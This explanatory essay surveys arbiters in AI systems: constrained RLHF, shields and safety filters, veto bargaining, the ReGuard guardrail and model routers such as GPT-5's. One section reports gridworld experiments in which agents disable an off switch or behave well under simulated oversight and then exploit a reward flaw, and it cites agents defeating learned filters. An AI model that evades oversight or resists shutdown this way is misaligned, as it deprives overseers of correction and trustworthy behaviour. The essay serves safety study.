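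| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
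| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's result on Llama is a clear case of safety compensation. The average cost is far below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of the answers unsafe. RePO does better on both models without reducing their average helpfulness scores. However, the fourth column uses the same cost model that guided RePO's training, and a model can learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe, but it mostly judged answers to different prompts, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

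### Safety tests, fixed penalties and choosing among answers

Even an average can be misleading if developers measure it only on the prompts they trained on. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train the model against a stricter version of the limit by adding a margin to the average cost. The margin is larger when costs vary more and smaller when there is more data. They then test the model on prompts held back from training and accept it only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can keep their old model.

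The user chooses how often the procedure may wrongly accept an unsafe model. With this set to 10%, the researchers ran 30 trials and saw no failures. They also tried five limits between 0 and −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF met the three looser ones but missed −9 and −12. They ran this comparison only once, so it gives little idea of how often Safe RLHF would fail. The guarantee covers only the average cost, which allows safety compensation. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The researchers point out that harmful prompts may become more common, or users may rephrase them to evade detection.

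*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed weight. Its objective subtracts this weight times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and subtracts nothing when the average is within the limit. In the example with A and B, any weight above 1.5 produces the right mix, because the agent can choose A a quarter of the time without penalty, but choosing it more often adds more penalty than reward.

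They prove that if rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, a weight of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the excess at or below any $\varepsilon$ the designer chooses. In practice they chose a moderate weight by experiment and did not use $R_{\max}$, so the bound may be loose for the model they trained. Human raters preferred its answers to Safe RLHF's about 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Since the researchers also replaced the cost model, this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution. They, too, limit only the average, because they expect that limiting every answer would make training brittle.

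All of these methods retrain the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves it unchanged and weighs reward against the constraint when a user asks a question. In the version with the best results, the model writes several answers and a program arbitrates between them by picking the one with the highest weighted score, $r - \lambda c$.

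The researchers choose $\lambda$ using a small set of prompts. In their theory, average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search can find the smallest value that meets the limit. That value was 0.6 for Llama 3.2-3B. The model exceeded the limit at smaller values and was less helpful than necessary at larger ones. A developer can therefore tighten the limit without retraining the model, though the chosen value may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those used in the search.

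Safe RLHF still offered the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in their tests. Like Arbi-Q, this arbiter can choose only among the answers it receives, so if all of them are harmful, it still picks one. It also made much less difference when GPT-4o-mini did the grading, since the ratings barely changed with $\lambda$. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini mostly rating overall quality. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but one would also expect this result if $\lambda$ mainly affected features that only the scoring models detect.

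### Is a constraint just a weight in disguise?

In most of these methods, the agent ends up maximizing reward minus a weight times cost. A sceptic could say the constraint only adds a way of choosing the weight.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, under broad conditions, the best reward achievable within the limit equals the optimal value of the Lagrangian problem with the right multiplier. In the example, both are 5.5. The paper concludes that constraints and hand-picked weights give the same set of best trade-offs. Similarly, Liu and colleagues show that the best language model policy for a given $\lambda$ is the one a developer would get by training on the single reward $r - \lambda c$. A developer who already knew the right $\lambda$ could therefore do without the constraint.

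But the right $\lambda$ changes when the rewards change. Suppose the agent becomes more capable and A's reward rises from 10 to 20. If an engineer had cautiously fixed $\lambda$ at 2, the agent would always have chosen B before the change. Now A scores 12 and B scores 4, so the agent always chooses A, at four times the permitted cost. An adaptive multiplier would rise to 4, where the two behaviours score equally, and the agent would still choose A only a quarter of the time.

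The same adjustment keeps the limit in force when the units of reward change. When a programmer multiplied FindFood's rewards by ten, the additive arbiter steered the bunny into the wolf. Under a constraint, multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the weight on the constraint by ten, and the best policy stays the same.

Fixed weights also have trouble when the correct policy is random. At $\lambda = 1.5$, A and B have the same weighted score, so every mix of them does too, including choosing A all the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. If both weights are below 1, the agent neglects at least one of the regions it has to monitor. If either is above 1, it stays in one region forever or, if the two weights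 are equal, has no reason to divide its time correctly. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same. No choice of weights singles out the correct policy, which chooses at random between the two moves available in each region.

They solve this by keeping the multiplier running after training and letting the policy respond to it. They prove that the agent's behaviour then meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the maximum reward. The policy at any single moment may still be wrong, which matters for developers who stop training a model and then release it. For example, the agent in the table would choose A forever if someone froze it at round 6 or round 10.

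Language models are less prone to such ties. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so each value of $\lambda$ has a single best policy, which can be random. Suppose the agent initially chose A and B equally often and had a Kullback–Leibler drift penalty with a weight of 1. A fixed $\lambda$ of about 1.77 would make it choose A a quarter of the time. With the same settings, it would choose A almost always once A's reward reached 20, so the drift penalty prevents ties but doesn't solve the problem of changing rewards.

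The equivalence can also fail when the agent is unsure how its environment works and has to plan for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the Lagrangian solution and the best constrained reward differ under this uncertainty but match without it.

The sceptic is therefore right that a constraint and a weight can lead to the same policy under fixed conditions. They lead to different policies when conditions change, and the counterfactual test measures that difference.

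### Who sets the goal

By this test, the multiplier in the example has little influence of its own. Changing its starting value alters the early rounds but not the long-run mix. Changing $d$ from 1 to 2 doubles how often the agent chooses A, and so does halving A's cost from 4 to 2. The reward still determines what the agent tries to achieve within the limit, and if $d$ were 4 or more, the reward alone would determine the agent's choices. But when the limit restricts the agent, the people who define the cost and choose $d$ decide how much harm the system may do in pursuit of reward.

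The definition of cost can matter a great deal. Pandit and colleagues scored 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model with two cost models. Their own rated 786 safe, while Safe RLHF's rated only 94 safe. Human experts confirmed 714 of the 786, so the older cost model evidently rejected hundreds of acceptable answers. In one case it gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to keywords and to training on pairwise rankings, which push one of two harmless answers towards a higher cost. The test favoured their own model, since they chose prompts of the kind it was built for, and Dai and colleagues had measured 85% to 96% accuracy for the Safe RLHF cost model on their own data. Still, a language model trained against one cost model would face a very different constraint from one trained against the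 other, even with the same nominal limit.

The new cost model also reflects a value judgment, because any answer with potentially harmful information was labelled unsafe, regardless of why the user wanted it. A novelist and a burglar who ask the same question about locks therefore face the same limit.

Whoever chooses the prompts also influences whether a model meets the limit, because the limit applies to the average cost across them. If a model's answers have costs of −3, +2 and +2, the average is about 0.33 and the model breaks a limit of 0. Adding another easy prompt whose answer has a cost of −3 lowers the average to −0.5, so the model now complies even though it still gives the same two unsafe answers.

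Finally, developers can renegotiate the limit $d$, unlike a strict priority rule that puts safety ahead of any amount of reward. The multiplier measures how much they would gain by raising it. Raising the limit by one unit was worth 1.5 when A's reward was 10, and is worth 4 when A's reward is 20, although the adaptive multiplier still holds the agent to the old limit. As a system gets better at the risky behaviour, its developers have more to gain from allowing more of it.

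## Arbiters that block or replace actions

A shield checks every action separately and stops any that could break a rule, however much reward it would earn. A limit on average harm, by contrast, lets safe behaviour in one situation offset harm in another.

### Computing a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment before the agent starts to learn. They write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The model can be rough, but it has to cover everything the environment might do that affects safety.

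They then treat safety as a game between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks what happens next. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game means finding every state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to next is in this set. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so the shield blocks any action that could leave the car unable to stop in time.

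The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, 6 litres could enter before it was allowed to close the valve, and the tank would be full. The shield therefore blocks opening when the level is above 93. If the agent closed the valve, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve could reopen, so when the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The shield contains nothing about saving energy, which is the agent's task.

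The guarantee holds only if the environment fits the model. When Alshiekh and colleagues solve the game, they count any departure from the model as a win for the system. If 3 litres could flow in each second, this shield would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model from data and keeps updating it. But to learn more about the dangers, the agent has to explore, sometimes beyond what the current shield allows, which makes it somewhat less safe.

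### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and substitutes a safe one if the choice is unsafe, so developers can add it to a finished policy. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks its own action only if every ranked action is unsafe.

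Alshiekh and colleagues designed both kinds of shield for minimum interference, which means blocking an action only when safety requires it. They prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield does not rank safe actions.

Control engineers call similar arbiters safety filters. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback takes over. It adds that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the intervention mechanism.

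### Shields with a risk threshold

In many environments every action carries some risk, and a shield that demanded certainty would have nothing left to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, block only actions that are too risky compared with the alternatives. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of a violation after action $a$ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, and let $p^*$ be the lowest such probability among the available actions. The shield allows $a$ if

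$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p^*$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest action remains, and at $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. At $\delta = 0.5$ the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the agent may accept 2%, and if the safest has a risk of 20%, it may accept 40%.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) also uses a fixed ceiling, such as 1%. If no action is below the ceiling, the shield allows only the safest one.

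Both versions look a limited number of steps ahead, partly because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 if the agent runs forever. They also assume the agent will be careful later. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices, each allowed by the shield, can add up to a high risk.

In Pac-Man, a shield with a horizon of ten steps raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose from 1% to 7%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Looking ahead ten steps wasn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, though the shield still improved the scores.

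A strict shield can also stop an agent from making progress on its task. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower $\delta$ slightly when progress stops and restore it when progress resumes. Because the constraint then depends on performance, an agent that learned from total reward could in principle discover that stalling for a while gives it access to riskier actions with higher reward.

### Does a veto set the goal?

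In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied a similar arrangement in local government. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget that voters can accept or reject. If voters reject it, a fallback budget applies. The agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible.

In a simple version, the fallback, or status quo, is 0, a single veto holder's ideal outcome is 3, and the proposer's is 10. The veto holder accepts anything at least as close to 3 as the status quo is, which means anything from 0 to 6. The proposer therefore offers 6, and the veto holder accepts it, though she is no better off than at 0. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) gives the general rule that, when the status quo is 0, the veto holder accepts any positive proposal up to twice her expected ideal point.

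We can apply the counterfactual test by changing one number at a time.

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Veto holder's ideal rises from 3 to 4 | 8 |
| Proposer's ideal rises from 10 to 20 | 6 |
| Proposer's ideal falls from 10 to 5 | 5 |
| Proposer's ideal falls from 10 to 0 | 0 |
| Status quo rises from 0 to 2 | 4 |

The veto holder's preferences determine how far the proposer can go, but the proposer chooses the outcome within that range. If the proposer wants 5 and 5 is within the range, the outcome is 5 whether the veto holder would prefer 3 or 4.

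A shield influences the goal even less, because it has no ideal point and treats all safe actions alike. If the water tank's designers rewarded the agent for keeping the water hot instead of for saving energy, the agent would use the valve differently, and the shield would allow it as long as the tank didn't overflow or run dry.

Romer and Rosenthal's main finding is that a worse status quo gives the setter more power. In Oregon, for example, each school district could levy a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus about 6% a year, so some districts had much lower fallback budgets than others. In the model, a low fallback lets the setter threaten voters with badly funded schools and win approval for a larger budget than the voters would like.

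Something similar can happen with a shield whose threshold is relative to the risk of the safest action. At $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows a 2% risk when the safest action carries 1%, but a 40% risk when the safest carries 20%. If risky actions earn more, the agent may gain by getting into situations where every action is dangerous. A fixed ceiling on risk removes this advantage, because the agent has to take the safest action when none is safe enough.

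The agenda-setter result also assumes that the proposer knows what the veto holder will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) considers a proposer who is unsure and can offer a menu of options. Under some conditions, such as when the veto holder's ideal point is less likely to be high than low, the proposer does best to let the veto holder choose anything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. The veto holder then often gets exactly what she wants. This offers little reassurance about shields, because an agent that trains against a fixed shield can learn by trial and error what the shield allows.

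A veto holder may also be unable to judge the proposals. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which a proposer picks one of eight policies and the veto holder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate it. In equilibrium, the proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84% of the time. But a veto holder who can't evaluate the policy suspects that the proposer picked it for his own benefit and accepts about 17% of the time, so only 34% of all proposals pass. A shield with an accurate model of the risks avoids this problem. An arbiter judging proposals it doesn't understand will either let some bad ones through or reject many good ones.

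### When the fallback takes over

A veto generally leaves the choice of goal to the proposer. This is no longer true when the shield blocks actions often, because something else has to happen in place of each blocked action.

Suppose a robot's policy moves it one metre towards a loading bay at each step, while the shield's fallback moves it one metre back towards its charger. If the shield blocks a fraction $q$ of the steps, the robot advances by an average of $(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$ metres per step. At 10% blocking, it advances by 0.8 metres per step. At 60%, it moves back by 0.2 metres per step and ends up at the charger, although no one gave it that goal. If the fallback stood still instead, the robot would advance by 0.4 metres per step at 60% blocking and eventually reach the bay. When blocking is frequent, changing the fallback changes the destination, so by the counterfactual test, the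 fallback is part of the system's effective objective.

Designers may give the fallback action little thought. When Alshiekh and colleagues' post-posed shield has to select an action itself, it uses an "arbitrary but fixed" safe one. This action hardly matters if the shield uses it once a day, but it can dominate the system's behaviour if the shield uses it at every other step. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a post-posed shield can reduce performance by forcing the system into a safe but suboptimal policy.

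Some overrides also last longer than one step. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) models such overrides for drones, and the probability that the supervisor hands back control can depend on how long the override has lasted. The drone's own policy then has to continue from wherever the supervisor left the drone.

### Learning under overrides

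The agents in these examples keep the same policy when something overrides them. A learning agent may adapt, and how it adapts depends on its learning algorithm.

Langlois and Everitt use the modified-action Markov decision process to study arbiters that block or replace actions. It adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to an ordinary Markov decision process, which turns the agent's virtual policy into the empirical one. Without an arbiter, this function equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

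Q-learning ignores overrides. After the system executes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $R$ and arrives in state $s'$, a Q-learning agent updates its estimate of the action's value with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

The agent credits the reward to the action that the system executed, even if it had proposed another. Like the Q-learning AvoidWolf module, it also assumes that it will take its highest-valued action next, whether or not the arbiter would allow it. The update doesn't include $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt prove that the agent learns the values that would be correct without overrides, provided that the system executes every action in every state often enough. A shield that always blocks an action breaks this condition, so the agent never observes the action's result and can't learn how bad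 it is.

Other algorithms maximize total reward directly. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and favour those that collect the most reward. If overrides lower an agent's reward, variants that avoid them will do better, even though the algorithm does not represent the overseer. Both adversarial incentives described earlier can therefore arise.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa, which learns from the agent's next action. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the policy would choose and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the system executes, so it takes future overrides into account but still ignores any override of its current action.

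They tested these algorithms on an off-switch problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent walks to a goal, and an off switch may interrupt it on the way unless it first presses a button that disables the switch.

They also designed a test of simulated oversight, in which the agent can do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, but the reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in either setting to earn 1 point more. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

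| Algorithm | Simulated oversight | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | Leaves it alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | Leaves it alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there | Disables it |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well when simulated, then exploits the flaw in reality | Disables it |

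Evolution strategies earned the most reward by finding a policy that deceives the supervisor. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned less, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because getting caught makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

But ignoring overrides isn't always safe. In another gridworld, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. The two algorithms that disable the off switch avoid the whisky. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drink it because they are indifferent to having their actions changed, even when the change damages them. This indifference is also why they don't resist an overseer.

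Developers can change this behaviour by choosing which action to record. If a Q-learning agent credits rewards to the action it proposed instead of the action executed, the override becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns to take it into account. One of the two update rules that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest for shields does this by giving a blocked action the reward earned by its substitute, so nothing discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions. The other rule penalises the blocked action, but the finished policy may still include unsafe actions. With either rule, the shield has to stay on after training.

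These experiments use tiny worlds. A shield computed from an accurate model would be hard to deceive, but a learned filter is easier to deceive. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

### Dependence on a shield

Even an agent that never resists its shield may come to rely on it. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by making the other snake crash. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing.

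They trained four agents with rewards that encouraged them to cut off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. A win added 100 points and a loss subtracted 100. One agent trained without a shield, and another with a shield that blocked actions with a risk above 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, which also deducted 100 points for every blocked action. One of these had a risk limit of 1% and the other 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a 1% shield.

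| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield, penalty of 100 | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield, penalty of 100 | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield on. With it off, the agent that had trained without a shield did best. Removing the shield reduced that agent's wins by 43, compared with 208 for the agent that had trained with a shield and no penalty.

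That agent had little chance to learn that crashing was bad, because the shield had kept it from crashing. The penalties helped but didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield penalizes an action that could lead to a crash some moves later, which teaches the agent less clearly than the crash itself would. They give only one win count for each combination, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they trained the agents again.

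*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) raises the same concern about robot controllers, which may grow dependent on a filter and perform badly without it. But training with a filter has advantages if the filter stays in place at deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) finds that robot policies trained with a filter learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

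An unshielded agent may not learn to be safe either. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield in a gridworld with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

An agent's dependence on the arbiter makes the arbiter more dangerous to tune. Suppose developers train an agent with a 1% ceiling and later raise the ceiling to 5% because customers find the system too slow. The agent can now take actions whose consequences it has never experienced, and it may use them badly. Developers who test the agent only with the original shield would probably miss this problem, since all four Snake agents looked equally safe when tested with the shield.

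### Guardrails that recover

Most guardrails for language-model agents can only allow or refuse an action. Refusing to answer a question is usually harmless, but an agent that refuses to steer a car towards safety may cause a crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a guardrail called ReGuard to replace a dangerous action with a safer one. ReGuard is a version of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, and developers can wrap it around another model without retraining that model.

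Its training relies on a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the world is from failure and becomes negative when a failure occurs. For a shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is

$$V = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

The value $V$ is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does everything it can to stay safe. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard learns a similar score for each action and uses it as both monitor and fallback. It lets an action through if the score is positive and otherwise substitutes its own action, which it scores as safer.

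Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard on language models that steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard that was retrained for this task and could only stop. The stop-only guard had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended when it intervened, but the vehicle reached its goal no more often than it did without a guard. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three language models.

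Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only guard didn't help much, because that guard had learned to detect whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard trains its monitor and fallback together, so it tends to intervene while the fallback can still recover. But it still overestimates its fallback's ability to recover, and detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would fail to do so.

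In the shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to bring the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much difference between the models.

In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. It gave advice only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe.

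| Driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure without | Failure with | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

These results show that ReGuard can phrase advice persuasively, but they don't show whether it can determine the right advice, because Pandya and colleagues used a separate system with access to the simulation's true state to put the correct steering action in its prompt.

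ReGuard determines much more of the system's goal than a shield that rarely intervenes does. With the simulated drivers, it gave advice at well over half of the steps, so its objective shaped most of the journey. Pandya and colleagues point out that frequent intervention isn't necessarily bad, because a weak agent needs a lot of correction. In the first driving test, they also let ReGuard steer at every step with no other agent involved. It reached the goal 77.3% of the time, so it can often do the whole task rather than only veto another agent's actions.

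Even with a simple constraint like the shopping agent's $50 limit, a recovery guardrail has to choose what to remove from the cart, whereas a guard that only blocks the checkout leaves that choice to the user. The recovery guardrail's margin measures only money, so if a cart contains medicine and a toy at the same price, removing either one improves the margin equally. Someone has to add the user's priorities to the guardrail's objective, or leave the choice to the agent or the user.

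## Routers that choose which model answers

A router sends the whole request to one model, much as Arbi-Q's arbiter gives control to a module. It acts earlier than a guardrail like ReGuard, which checks an action that a model has already proposed.

William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, dated the idea of using an ensemble of models to around 2018 (Fortune, 2025). In *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, Mills (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a routing service with 8 million users and 400 models, for more than $8 billion. Mills attributes the boom in routing to worries about cost.

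### What a router optimizes

Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, describes a typical design, which chooses from more than 40 models in two steps. The router first removes every model that can't serve the request, for example because it doesn't accept images. It then uses the request and the conversation so far to estimate how well each remaining model would answer, and picks one based on whether the customer has set it to favor quality, cost or a balance of the two.

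A simple formula for such a choice is

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_m \bigl[\hat q_m(x) - w_c\,c_m(x) - w_t\,t_m(x)\bigr]$$

where $\hat q_m(x)$ is the predicted quality of model $m$'s answer to request $x$, $c_m(x)$ is its price and $t_m(x)$ is how long the user has to wait. The weights $w_c$ and $w_t$ set how much quality the router will give up to save a cent or a second. Commercial routers may use other formulas, but a router that trades quality against price needs something that does the job of $w_c$.

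Suppose a service has a fast model, which costs 1 cent per answer, and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and costs 10 cents per answer. The service receives three kinds of request in equal numbers, and the router correctly predicts what percentage of each model's answers will be good.

| Request | Fast model | Reasoning model | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
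| Name a capital city | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| Explain a tax form | 80 | 92 | 12 |
| Check whether two drugs interact | 70 | 95 | 25 |

The reasoning model costs 9 cents more, so a router that ignores waiting time picks it only when the gain is more than $9w_c$.

| Weight on cost | Requests sent to the reasoning model | Average quality | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 95.3 | 10 cents |
| 1 | Tax, drugs | 95.0 | 7 cents |
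| 2 | Drugs | 91.0 | 4 cents |
| 3 | None | 82.7 | 1 cent |

Raising the cost weight from 0 to 1 saves 30% of the money and barely lowers quality. That result might encourage an operator to raise the weight further, but at a weight of 3, questions about drug interactions go to the model that is wrong 30% of the time. A weight on speed can have the same effect. If the reasoning model takes 60 seconds longer, a speed weight of 0.2 points per second adds 12 points to the quality gain it needs to be chosen. At a cost weight of 1, the required gain rises from 9 points to 21, so the tax question goes to the fast model even though no price has changed.

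The router's objective therefore passes the counterfactual test, since changing it changes the answers users receive even when both models stay the same. But the objective is narrow, because it determines only which requests go to the expensive model. The content of the answers depends on each model's training.

Safety enters the formula only as part of quality, so the source of the quality estimate matters a lot. Microsoft's router can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and other developers, which don't all refuse the same requests. If a router learned its estimates from user ratings, and users rated refusals low, it could learn to send borderline requests to whichever model refuses least. Customers can partly protect against this by restricting the router to a subset of models, which rules out the others regardless of how heavily cost is weighted. Mills likewise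 lists trust in a provider among the priorities that companies can set, alongside cost, speed and performance.

### The GPT-5 router

The best-documented router with a safety role is ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them in real time. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

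OpenAI trained the router, which is the arbiter here, continuously while the product was running. The training used data on when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and how often answers were correct by OpenAI's measurements. None of these signals measures harm, and a user who likes a flattering or dangerous answer has no reason to switch models.

The choice of model still affected safety. OpenAI tested both models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and used other language models to grade the answers. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted to the percentage of unsafe answers.

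| Subject of the jailbreak | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |

If the router had sent 10% of the jailbreaks about non-violent crime to the reasoning model, about 6.0% of the system's answers to those jailbreaks would have been unsafe. If it had sent 90%, 1.1% would have been unsafe. These figures assume that the jailbreaks sent to each model are equally hard to resist. A router trained only to satisfy users and save time would therefore have determined the system's failure rate as a side effect.

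Shortly after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. This is a before-and-after comparison, and OpenAI had also replaced the models themselves, so the router may not account for the whole increase.

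The other event comes closer to isolating the router's effect. Within days of the launch, Altman said that the router had made GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). If so, users saw a worse system although its models were the same. However, Altman had an interest in blaming the router, since many users were complaining about the new models. OpenAI promised to improve the router's decisions and show which model was active, and it let users go back to older models such as GPT-4o.

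Analysts at SemiAnalysis argued that OpenAI was preparing to use the router to earn money from ChatGPT's free users, writing that "it all begins with the router". This was a prediction, and the training signals in the system card don't include revenue. But a company could make its router favour profitable requests just by adding another term to the formula, and users couldn't easily tell.

### A safety role for the router

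On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". The reason it gave in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) was that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The jailbreak results above are consistent with this, but resisting manipulation is a different skill from helping someone in distress.

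By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system, and some users of GPT-4o were unhappy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reposted by Willison (2025). He explained that the system worked message by message and could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. The switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

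For the messages it caught, this rule worked quite differently from the formula. Let $D(x)$ be 1 if the system detects distress in message $x$ and 0 otherwise. The router then followed something like

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} m_{\text{safe}} & \text{if } D(x) = 1 \\ \text{the user's choice, or } m^*(x) & \text{if } D(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

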